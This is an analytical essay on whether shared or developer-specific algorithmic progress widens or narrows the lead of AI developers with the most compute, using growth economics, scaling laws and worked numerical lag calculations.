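# Shared versus self-generated algorithmic progress in models of AI leads

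## The two assumptions and the ways to measure a lead

Developers of artificial intelligence make their systems more capable mainly by training with more computing power ("compute") and by finding better algorithms, which get more capability out of each unit of compute. A few developers have far more compute than the rest. Anyone who models competition among them has to decide whether better algorithms put the developer with the most compute further ahead or cause it to lose its advantage.

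Some models assume exogenous progress, in which efficiency gains are available to every developer and arrive at a rate that no developer's own effort affects. Other models assume endogenous progress, in which a developer's gains depend on its own research input. A leader with more resources for research then improves faster and can use the improvement to do still more research. Many models mix the two assumptions. Under either assumption, the gap between the same two developers can grow by one measure of a lead and shrink by another.

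### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Training compute, written C, is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Developers use research compute to run experiments and, once AI systems do research themselves, to run those systems. They use inference compute to run finished models for customers.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final training runs of its released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, against $4.1 billion on research and development compute. So a developer could lead in training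 compute without leading in research compute, which drives algorithmic gains in endogenous models.

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is how much capability a developer gets from a unit of training compute, relative to a fixed starting date. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) instead describes it by the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, A has tripled. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading because A also includes gains from better training data, which may account for much of the improvement, as Epoch AI points out in a survey of the evidence.

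Multiplying the two gives effective compute, A × C. An early version appears in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which estimated how far one would have had to scale up the models of 2012 to match those of 2018. For the largest experiments, the estimate was a factor of 7.5 million, the product of a 300,000-fold growth in raw compute and a 25-fold gain in efficiency.

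The source of progress affects the size of a lead. For example, a leader might train on 400 units of compute and a follower on 100, with equal efficiency, so the compute ratio k is 4. A new method triples efficiency. If both developers have it, their effective compute is 1,200 and 300, and the leader still has four times as much. If only the leader has it, the figures are 1,200 and 100, and the ratio is 12.

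Effective compute is a single number, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists what it leaves out. Some training steps have to run one after another, so extra chips do not speed them up. An innovation may save more compute at one scale than at another. Progress may also reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it makes new ones possible. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is an example of this last problem. Epoch AI notes that it lets a developer reach a known level of capability with less compute, but does not give access to higher capabilities for the same compute. A follower that relies on distillation can therefore look closer to the leader than it is.

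### Where the two words come from

The terms "exogenous" and "endogenous" come from the economics of growth. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, technology improves over time, but nothing inside the model makes it improve. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, describes Solow's technology as a public input from outside, which every firm can use in full and nobody earns anything by supplying. In Romer's own model, firms do research because they expect to profit from the results, so growth comes from the economic system itself and not from forces that "impinge from outside", as Romer (1994) put it in *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*. This model implied that growth should speed up as research effort expanded, but in the industrialized economies it had not. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, therefore kept the research but changed how strongly it drives growth.

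Endogenous knowledge can still be shared. Romer assumed that anyone doing research has "free access to the entire stock of knowledge". In his model, a patent stops a rival from making the product but not from studying the design and learning from it. Knowledge is therefore endogenous to the economy as a whole. Models of AI leads use "endogenous" more narrowly, for gains that depend on each developer's own research. Romer recounts that Zvi Griliches took a middle position in 1979, dividing the benefits of a firm's research into a part the firm can keep and a part that escapes to everyone as a side effect.

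It helps, then, to ask separately who discovers an improvement, who can use it, and who gains most from it. In *Paul Romer*, Jones (2019) distinguishes whether many people can use an idea at once without wearing it out, which is true of all ideas, from whether the discoverer can keep others from using it, which depends on institutions such as patents and trade secrets. The same distinction applies to AI, since ten laboratories could use a training method as easily as one, but secrecy stops them.

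The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, shows that who discovers an improvement, who can use it and who benefits most are separate questions. Google researchers discovered it and published it for everyone to use, but the benefit was unequal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the largest efficiency gains grow with the scale of training, and inferred that algorithmic progress has helped developers with more compute more than it has helped small ones. *GATE* gives the hypothetical example of an innovation that halves the compute needed for a tiny model and cuts it tenfold for an enormous one. An improvement can therefore be exogenous and available to everyone and still widen a lead.

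Studies sometimes make the exogenous assumption without stating it. The Epoch AI survey acknowledges that its author estimated the growth of efficiency with a statistical model in which all laboratories have equally good software on any given date, and it calls that assumption clearly false.

### Ratio, logarithmic gap and lag

The simplest measure of a lead is the ratio of effective compute, the leader's A × C divided by the follower's. The logarithmic gap is the natural logarithm of this ratio. It is useful because it is the sum of the efficiency gap x (the logarithm of the leader's efficiency over the follower's) and the logarithm of the compute ratio k. In the example where the leader keeps the new method to itself, the ratio of 12 becomes a gap of about 2.5, of which 1.1 comes from better methods and 1.4 from more compute.

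The lag is the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now. Write g for the yearly logarithmic growth of the leader's efficiency and n for that of its compute. As long as both have been steady over the period in question,

lag = logarithmic gap ÷ (g + n).

The ratio and the logarithmic gap always rise and fall together because they are the same quantity on two scales. The lag can move in the opposite direction because calculating it involves dividing by the pace of progress. If the leader has four times the follower's effective compute and its own grows fourfold a year, the follower is a year behind. If growth then speeds up to 36-fold a year and the ratio widens to six, the follower is only six months behind once that pace has lasted six months, even though its disadvantage in effective compute has grown by half. A slowdown has the reverse effect. With growth of about 41% a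 year, a ratio of only two means a lag of two years.

Published comparisons of AI models usually report a time lag and sometimes also a gap in test scores. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In an earlier Epoch AI comparison, the lag was three months and the gap was about 7 points. The lag grew by a third and the score gap by about a seventh.

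A lag also doesn't measure the leader's progress since it passed the follower's level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag by subtracting the date when a proprietary model first matched an open model's score from the open model's release date. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, having matched GPT-5.4 with a score of 51. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60 by then, but the lag would still have been 3.4 months if it had scored 70. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity.

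### Hoarded ideas and the two cars

The difference between a lead in size and a lead in time once overturned an argument about AI competition. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) asked whether a single AI project could grow strong enough to take over the world even if AI progress were gradual and many projects took part. He argued from military history that, since the Industrial Revolution, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have defeated them all. If the AI era resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.

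Kokotajlo used a toy model to answer the usual objection that no project could get that far ahead, since it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project innovates at its own rate and chooses whether to publish or hoard each innovation. It can use its own hoard and everything public. The leader does not need to outpace the world, because it has the world's public innovations as well as the largest hoard. Its lead over the runner-up grows because it produces hoarded innovations slightly faster. Kokotajlo thought the lead would grow even faster if innovations also raised the rate of innovation.

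He expected leaks and spying to speed up far less than research, because human institutions would still do the leaking. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but needed four more years to build a bomb.

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage, the ability to take over the world). He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

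He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them keeps growing, but the second car still reaches every point three seconds after the first. This represents the case in which all projects keep all their ideas to themselves. More realistically, he suggested, the leader might find 10% of its new ideas in-house and take 90% from public discoveries. Those public discoveries act like a wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks dramatically.

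Suppose the leader's stock of ideas doubles every year, and the leader starts with 200 ideas while the follower starts with 100. The leader is then a year ahead. Each project makes in-house discoveries in proportion to the ideas it can use. In the public case, the follower also receives the nine tenths of the leader's new ideas that come from public sources.

| Year | Leader's ideas | Gap in ideas, all hoarded | Lag, all hoarded | Gap in ideas, 90% public | Lag, 90% public |
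|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 12 months | 100 | 12 months |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 12 months | 107 | 5.4 months |
| 2 | 800 | 400 | 12 months | 115 | 2.7 months |
| 3 | 1,600 | 800 | 12 months | 123 | 1.4 months |

With full hoarding the gap in ideas grows eightfold, yet the leader has exactly twice the follower's stock throughout and stays a year ahead. With mostly public progress the leader ends up 23 ideas further in front and almost eleven months less far ahead. The ratio of the two stocks falls from 2 to 1.08. (Kokotajlo counts the lag forward, as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present stock. For the two cars that comes to the same thing. When shared progress is accelerating it gives a shorter figure, about seven months instead of twelve at the start of the public case.)

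Kokotajlo thought the corrected model pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion, with a strong automatic force against decisive advantage wherever progress is spread over many projects. One reader thought the correction made only a marginal difference. Kokotajlo still considered a decisive advantage possible, and guessed that a single corporation could probably gain one if it was doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

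Another commenter asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas, in which case the shrinking time lead would hardly matter. Kokotajlo replied that it might. He had tied power to clock time and assumed that the necessary time shrinks as technology speeds up, but he suspected that a better model would tie power directly to ideas.

Changing the unit does not fix the 2019 argument, though. If the necessary time shrinks in exact proportion as the pace rises, the threshold is a fixed number of ideas. A 30-year lead at ten ideas a year and a three-year lead at a hundred a year both equal 300 ideas. A project that enters the acceleration three years ahead has a surplus of 30 ideas and must increase it tenfold. In the table, the pace of discovery rises eightfold over three years. The full hoarder's surplus also rises eightfold, while the surplus of the project that relies mostly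 on public ideas rises by less than a quarter. In either unit, the leader's prospects depend on how much of its progress it generates itself.

The commenter's question matters more if power increases in sudden jumps. If a few hoarded ideas unlock one overwhelming capability, a surplus of 123 could matter a great deal even if it amounts to a lead of only six weeks. The leader would then have about six weeks to use that capability.

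## Progress that reaches every developer

In the simplest exogenous model, every developer's efficiency follows the same trend, and the leader differs from the rest only in compute. Developers in any real industry keep some methods to themselves, but the argument for this assumption is that those methods contribute little compared with the ones they share.

### Why methods spread

A company can lock a model's trained parameters on a secured server, but methods are harder to confine, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Methods exist in code, documents and employees' heads, and many are compact enough to pass on in a conversation. The study identifies 44 ways an adversary could obtain them, and the experts consulted thought that obtaining them through people was highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries.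 Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as a "single, tightly connected ecosystem".

Buck and Anders guess that the information you get from working inside a frontier AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They give this estimate in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They doubt that the companies have much "secret sauce", since open-weight models are not far behind despite less compute and worse data.

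If efficiency triples every year, a developer whose methods are 2.5 months ahead gets about 26% more out of its compute, which is small compared with a tenfold advantage in compute. This conversion is rough because the 2.5-month guess is about information useful for making AI safe, not about efficiency. Buck and Anders note that open-weight developers probably relied heavily on distillation, so their algorithms may be further behind than their models' capabilities suggest. Developers can also keep some secrets for longer. OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, quiet for about ten months, and a ten-month lead across all methods would let a developer get 2.5 times as much out of its compute.

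Secrecy could also increase. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can protect their methods much better than they do now, although the strongest protection would restrict researchers' travel and communication and might require government help. The common trend therefore approximates an industry that has not taken those steps.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked whether algorithms that learn from less data would help data-poor firms catch up with data-rich ones. They found two opposing effects. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown applied the same reasoning to compute in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

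In their model, a developer invests money in training. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, and the quality of algorithms determines how much performance those operations produce. Both improve over time and are the same for every developer. The model assumes that each developer's investment stays constant and that developers can use only the AI models they train themselves.

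The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment every year, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment yields more performance every year. Both effects come from the same improvement, so the progress that lets a small developer reach last year's frontier also lets a large developer build better models.

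Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large compute investor, a secondary developer and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with "Capability X". Suppose the three have 100, 10 and 1 units of compute, the capability requires 300 units of effective compute, and efficiency starts at one and triples every year. The large investor reaches the capability after one year, the secondary developer after 3.1 years and the individual after 5.2. When the secondary developer reaches it, the large investor has 3,000 units of effective compute and may have found capabilities that nobody else can reach.

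Because every developer faces the same relationship between investment and performance, the largest investor has the best model on every date and crosses every threshold first. Tucker and colleagues make the same point about data, arguing that better algorithms do not change firms' ranking if all firms have the same ones.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the work, Heim and Pilz suggest that large investors may push the frontier forward faster than smaller groups can catch up. Equal efficiency gains alone do not produce that result. With constant budgets, the large investor in the example always has ten times the secondary developer's effective compute and stays 2.1 years ahead. The gap widens only if the leader increases its spending faster or keeps some improvements to itself, both of which the summary lists as complications.

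The ratio between developers can also change while their ranking stays the same. Tucker and colleagues distinguish improvements that multiply the data a firm has from improvements that act like a fixed addition to it. If a leader has 400 units of compute and a follower has 100, a public resource worth 300 extra units to each raises their totals to 700 and 400 and lowers the ratio from 4 to 1.75. An open-weight model that anyone can build on may work partly this way. The common-trend model assumes that all shared progress is multiplicative.

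### How long the lead lasts

If the leader has k times the follower's compute and both have efficiency A, the ratio of their effective compute is k however fast A grows, because A cancels. The gap in log effective compute is therefore ln k.

As long as both developers' compute grows at the same rate n, dividing that gap by the pace of progress gives

lag = ln k ÷ (g + n).

For example, the leader might have ten times the follower's compute, with efficiency tripling and compute quadrupling every year for both. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, so the lag is ln 10 ÷ ln 12, or 0.93 years (about 11 months). If efficiency did not improve, the lag would be 20 months. Shared progress cuts the lead in time almost in half but leaves the tenfold lead in effective compute unchanged.

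Both growth rates are realistic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would shorten the lag in the example to about 10 months. For efficiency, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold growth a year. But the uncertainty is large. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a range from no growth to fiftyfold. The lag varies much less than these estimates do:

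| Yearly growth in shared efficiency | Lag with ten times less compute |
|---|---|
| None | 20 months |
| Twofold | 13 months |
| Threefold | 11 months |
| Tenfold | 7.5 months |
| Fiftyfold | 5 months |

(Compute quadruples every year in each row.)

The formula can also account for methods that spread with a delay. If the follower receives every method d years late, the leader's efficiency stays ahead by g × d in log terms, and the lag becomes (ln k + g × d) ÷ (g + n). With a delay of 2.5 months, the 11-month lag in the example grows to 12. The delay matters more when progress is very fast, because as g rises, the part of the lag that comes from compute shrinks toward zero and the total approaches d. A leader with ten times the compute would then be ahead by little more than the time its methods take to reach the follower.

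Shared progress therefore removes the algorithmic part of a lead but leaves the part that comes from compute. Followers converge with the leader only if another condition holds, such as a falling compute ratio or a performance ceiling that everyone eventually reaches.

### Meek models

In practice, the leaders' budgets have grown quickly. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) includes this growth in its model and still concludes that followers would catch up. It compares a frontier developer that spends more every year with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every training run. Both start with the same budget, and both benefit from better hardware and algorithms.

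Three yearly growth factors drive the result:

- Hardware gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, for both developers.
- Algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective, for both developers.
- Investment grows by a factor of 3.57, for the frontier developer only.

The meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year, while the frontier developer's grows 14-fold. By the measures used so far, the frontier developer's lead grows rapidly, with the ratio between the two rising from one at the start to 70 after 3.3 years and about 340,000 after ten.

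Gundlach and colleagues measure the gap differently, by the difference in loss. Loss is the error a language model makes in predicting text, so lower is better. They use a standard scaling law,

loss = B × E^(−α) + L₀,

where E is effective compute, B is a constant, α is 0.155, and L₀ is an error of 1.7 that no amount of compute removes. Each further multiplication of effective compute reduces the remaining error by the same proportion, so the absolute improvements keep shrinking. With g_h, g_a and g_i for the growth factors of hardware, algorithms and investment, and E₀ for the starting effective compute, the gap after t years is

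B × [(g_h g_a)^t E₀]^(−α) − B × [(g_h g_a g_i)^t E₀]^(−α).

Both terms shrink toward zero. The frontier developer's term shrinks faster, so the gap first opens and then closes. It is widest when

t = ln[ln(g_h g_a g_i) ÷ ln(g_h g_a)] ÷ (α ln g_i),

which is 3.3 years with these numbers. An older scaling law, with an α of 0.057, puts the peak at about ten years. The clock starts when the meek budget was enough for a frontier model. GPT-2 cost about $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and for a developer still spending that amount, the model puts the frontier's greatest advantage in the early to mid-2020s.

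Losses converge because loss has a lower limit. Shared progress keeps the meek developer moving toward that limit but does not reduce the ratio of effective compute between it and the leader. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) revises the framework to show that convergence depends on the choice of measure. The gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper bound, but the gap in the length of tasks a model can complete keeps growing.

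The revision can also be used to calculate the lag. With slightly different growth factors (1.36 for hardware, 2.8 for algorithms and 3.0 for investment), the meek developer follows the frontier's path at 55% of the frontier's speed, so it falls another 5.4 months behind every year. After ten years, it stands where the frontier stood four and a half years earlier, even though the difference in loss is disappearing. The lag would grow faster if shared progress were slower.

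### Equal gains do not close an existing gap

In the common-trend model, the leader and follower start with equal efficiency. Shared progress does not create that equality, because equal proportional gains leave any existing gap unchanged. For example, if the leader's algorithms are three times as efficient as the follower's, a new public method that triples everyone's efficiency changes the figures from 3 and 1 to 9 and 3. The efficiency gap, x, remains the logarithm of three.

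Closing the gap requires diffusion, in which the follower acquires methods the leader already has. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an international pause in AI development and includes diffusion as a separate term. The follower advances through its own research and also gains a fixed share of the capability gap every month. In Gan's main scenario, that share, δ, is about 10.6% a month, and a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower still needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lag, because diffusion weakens as the gap closes. Gan chose these values to fit a scenario and did not estimate them from data.

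Gan measures the gap on an index of capability, but the same rule can apply to efficiency. If followers also receive all new gains, then x shrinks at the rate δ and the lag is (x + ln k) ÷ (g + n). In the earlier example with ten times the compute, a threefold efficiency lead extends the lag from 11 months to 16. With Gan's diffusion rate, the lag falls to about 12.6 months after a year and 11.5 after two. It never falls below 11 months, because diffusion spreads methods but leaves the compute gap unchanged.

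A model can include shared progress, which gives every developer access to new methods, without including diffusion, which spreads existing methods to developers that lack them. In such a model, a leader would keep its head start in algorithms indefinitely. The evidence that methods leak supports including both shared progress and diffusion. But leaks take time, so a leader that keeps discovering methods can maintain a gap even though each one eventually leaks.

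### What happens if only some progress is shared

The people who built these models know that developers do not share gains equally. Pilz and colleagues observe that large investors can attract the best researchers and often discover improvements first. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which probably cost their internal teams less than outside customers pay.

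Parker Whitfill has argued that the equal-software assumption behind some estimates of the common trend could also bias the measured rate in either direction. According to an Epoch AI piece, true growth might be up to nine times slower than one of its author's papers estimated. Slower growth in shared efficiency would mean a longer lag.

Fogelson and colleagues call universal access a simplification too. A company might keep its data or algorithms secret, or find improvements that work only with its own combination of models and hardware. They reply that the long-run result still holds as long as shared algorithmic progress does not fall to zero.

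For measures with a ceiling, the reply is close to correct. Algorithmic progress doesn't have to be shared, because better hardware alone would keep increasing the meek developer's effective compute and eventually bring it to the ceiling. But the total shared progress, from hardware and algorithms together, has to keep growing without limit. Shared progress could stay above zero forever and still fade so quickly that its total is limited. If hardware and algorithms together gave a 3.9-fold gain in the first year, and the logarithmic gain then halved every year, the meek developer's effective compute would never grow more than about 15-fold.

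The larger difficulty is the time it takes to reach the long run. The table below uses the 2025 growth factors and assumes that the frontier developer keeps its full rate of progress while the meek developer receives only part of the algorithmic gains. It shows the gap in loss as a percentage of the initial reducible loss, which is the part of the loss that more compute can remove.

| Share of algorithmic progress that reaches everyone | Largest gap in loss | Years until the gap falls to 10% |
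|---|---|---|
| All | 24% | 10 |
| Half | 40% | 17 |
| A quarter | 50% | 25 |
| None (hardware gains only) | 65% | 44 |

(Shares refer to logarithmic growth, so half of a 2.8-fold yearly gain is a 1.7-fold gain.)

The gap closes in every row, as the reply predicts. But if only a quarter of algorithmic progress is shared, the largest gap is twice as big and takes two and a half times as long to fall to 10%. Fogelson and colleagues themselves warn that frontier models may pull ahead in the short term and that convergence may take a long time. Who leads over the next five or ten years depends far more on how much progress is shared than on whether any is shared at all.

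The reply also does not depend on sharing. If a follower's effective compute keeps growing without limit, whether through shared progress, its own research or a larger budget, it will approach a ceiling whatever the leader does. The two can therefore eventually converge on a measure with a ceiling even if the leader generates most of its progress itself and keeps it secret.

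## Progress that depends on each developer's own research compute

In the simplest endogenous model, a developer can use only the methods it has discovered itself, and it discovers them faster if it has more research compute. Methods leak too easily for any real industry to fit this model exactly. It is still a useful limiting case, because the leading companies do a lot of research that they do not share, and a rival that cannot copy the results has to repeat the experiments.

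### What experiments cost

Thinking up a new training method takes little compute, but testing it can take a lot. A method that helps a small model may do little for a large one, so developers test promising ideas on increasingly large models before risking a final training run on them.

Denain and Wu put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute, excluding final runs, at about $4.5 billion. The equivalent sums for MiniMax and Z.ai, based on a year of reported spending from around the same time, were about $109 million and $189 million. OpenAI outspent MiniMax about 15 to 1 on final runs and 41 to 1 on other research and development compute. For Z.ai, the ratios were 18 to 1 and 24 to 1. Spending somewhat overstates the amount of experimenting, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research and development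 compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion, up from $5 billion.

Companies other than OpenAI have also become more secretive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba keeps its best models closed and that Meta has been backing away from open releases. But Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after the Chinese developer DeepSeek succeeded with an open one. These examples concern the release of trained models, and a company can release a model without explaining how it found the methods behind it.

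### Whether scarcity produces better ideas

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Developers with so much less compute could still keep up if they had better ideas, but Epoch AI thinks their richer rivals are more likely to out-innovate them.

Rich companies can be expected to innovate more because experiments are expensive and because they can pay more for talent. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the difference is still about twofold after adjusting for purchasing power. The historical record also supports this expectation, since Google and OpenAI developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. The essay concedes that those discoveries may not have needed much compute. If so, the record doesn't show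 that compute is why rich companies innovate more.

The counterargument is that scarce compute forces developers to be efficient. A company with little compute has to look for methods that save it, and can risk trying an unproven method because a failed run wastes less. DeepSeek is the usual example. Its multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a language model needs to keep track of earlier text. Its group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains a model by scoring each answer against other answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a second model to estimate how good the answers should be. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and speculates that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1.

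DeepSeek's methods are real innovations, but weak evidence that a poor developer can overtake a rich one. R1 came after o1 had shown that reasoning models work, so comparing the two partly shows how cheaply a company can follow another. DeepSeek also published both methods, so OpenAI could use them too. Scarcity helps a follower catch up only if it leads to more good ideas than the leader's larger budget does, and only if the leader doesn't obtain those ideas.

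### The research law

Economists usually describe research with a law that Jones introduced in 1995. The growth of efficiency depends on how much research a developer does and on how many of the easier ideas it has already used:

efficiency growth = θ × S^p × A^(−b).

S is the developer's own research compute, A is its algorithmic efficiency, and the constant θ measures how productive its research is. The exponent p measures the returns to more input. If p is 1, doubling research compute doubles the growth rate. If p is lower, the growth rate less than doubles because teams working in parallel duplicate one another's work, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. If b is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research compute produces.

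Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use this law with experiment compute as the only input. They chose it partly for simplicity and say it is accurate only if compute, not labor, is the main bottleneck.

Research returns, r, equal p/b. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines r as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The two definitions agree when research input grows at a steady rate. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, r likewise depends on ideas getting harder to find and on diminishing returns from parallel work.

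The law has some support from other technologies. For several decades, the costs of transistors and solar panels fell by a roughly constant proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. But Eth and Davidson call most of their evidence speculative or indirect, and list the form of the law among the assumptions most likely to undermine their analysis.

Suppose now that research compute grows at a steady rate n. More compute raises the growth of efficiency by p × n a year, in proportional terms. Harder ideas lower it by b × g, where g is the growth rate of efficiency itself. The two effects balance when b × g = p × n, so in the long run

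g = r × n.

If efficiency grows faster than this, ideas become harder to find faster than growing compute can offset, and progress slows; if it grows more slowly, progress speeds up. With compute quadrupling every year and p equal to 1, half of any deviation disappears in about six months, which fits Whitfill and colleagues' remark that the adjustment takes months at today's growth rates. To match the earlier example, in which efficiency triples while compute quadruples, r has to be about 0.79.

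### From a compute ratio to an efficiency ratio

The law also determines the level of efficiency. Setting θ × S^p × A^(−b) equal to r × n and solving for A gives

A = [θ ÷ (r × n)]^(1/b) × S^r.

If the leader and the follower are equally productive researchers and their compute grows at the same rate, the part in brackets is the same for both and cancels, so the ratio of their efficiencies depends only on the ratio of their research compute. If that research compute ratio stays fixed at k, the leader's efficiency settles at k^r times the follower's. If the leader also has k times the training compute, its effective compute settles at k × k^r, or k^(1+r), times the follower's.

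| Research returns (r) | Efficiency ratio when k = 10 | Effective-compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.79 | 6.2 | 62 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.4 | 25 | 250 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 |

Estimates of r cover most of this range. Whitfill and colleagues cite about 0.95 for OpenAI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get about 1 by assuming that efficiency and research input both triple every year. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson report a median of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and their best guess for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4. Their image-recognition estimate uses the number of researchers as the input, so the return to compute would be lower if compute drove the gains and grew faster than the number of researchers. If AI systems do their own research, progress could accelerate without extra hardware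 when r is above 1, but 1 is not a threshold when each developer's research input is just the compute it buys.

A private lead is amplified, but only up to a limit as long as k is fixed. For example, two developers might start with equally efficient algorithms, and then one suddenly gets ten times the other's research compute. If r is 0.79 and p is 1, that developer's algorithms are 5.1 times as efficient as the other's after one year and 5.9 times after two, and the ratio then levels off at 6.2. By then the leader has used up the easier ideas, so it needs its extra compute just to improve at the same rate as the follower.

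The same mechanism erases an algorithmic lead when the leader has no compute advantage. If two developers have equal compute but one starts with algorithms three times as efficient, its advantage falls to a factor of 1.6 after one year and 1.15 after two, even though no methods leak to the other developer. Under shared progress without diffusion, the threefold advantage would last indefinitely. Private progress therefore preserves a compute lead better than shared progress does, but is worse at preserving a lead in algorithms alone.

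The limit disappears if k keeps rising. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their research and training compute kept growing at these rates, the ratio of their effective compute would eventually shift in Anthropic's favor by about 67% a year with private algorithms and r at 0.79, or by 33% a year with shared algorithms.

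The law can also quantify the argument from scarcity. Suppose p and b are both 1 and the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. The follower must get ten times as much out of each unit of research compute to have equally efficient algorithms, and a hundred times as much to match the leader's effective compute. If p and b are both 0.5, r is still 1, but the requirements fall to about three times and ten times, respectively. Duplication makes much of the leader's extra research redundant, so a follower with good judgment has a better chance.

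### The follower as a delayed copy

The leader's logarithmic gap is (1 + r) × ln k, and its effective compute grows at g + n, which equals (1 + r) × n. Dividing one by the other gives

lag = ln k ÷ n.

Higher research returns (r) widen the gap between the two developers, but they also make both developers progress faster in the same proportion, so the leader's lead in time doesn't change. If the leader has ten times the compute and compute quadruples every year, the leader is about 20 months ahead whether r is 0.5 or 2.

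| | Shared progress | Private progress |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 1 | 6.2 |
| Effective-compute ratio | 10 | 62 |
| Lag | 11 months | 20 months |

(The leader has ten times the compute. For both developers, compute quadruples and efficiency triples every year.)

The follower repeats the leader's progress after a fixed delay. If compute quadruples every year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had 20 months ago. It runs the same number of experiments as the leader did then, makes discoveries at the same rate and trains models of the same size, so it reaches each point on the leader's path 20 months later. This corresponds to Kokotajlo's example of two cars when developers keep all their ideas private. The lag would also be 20 months if algorithms never improved. Private progress therefore does not lengthen the lead in time that compute alone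 provides, whereas shared progress shortens it.

The two assumptions imply very different leads if compute growth slows. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of research and training compute eventually halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, because discoveries slow along with training. If compute only doubled every year, a private lead of 20 months would eventually grow to 40. If efficiency kept tripling for everyone despite the slowdown, the 11-month lag would grow only to 15.

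The copy is exact only if the follower is as good at research as the leader and has the same history of compute growth, shifted in time. A follower that suddenly gets a large data center will catch up faster than the formula implies, but its algorithms will take time to reflect the extra research.

### Forecasts with a single frontier

Several well-known forecasting models make algorithmic progress endogenous without specifying whether it is shared or belongs to the developer that produced it. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, predicts when AI will automate coding and then research. Its software progress depends on the compute and labor of one leading project. An earlier version counted only labor, and adding experiment compute delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year.

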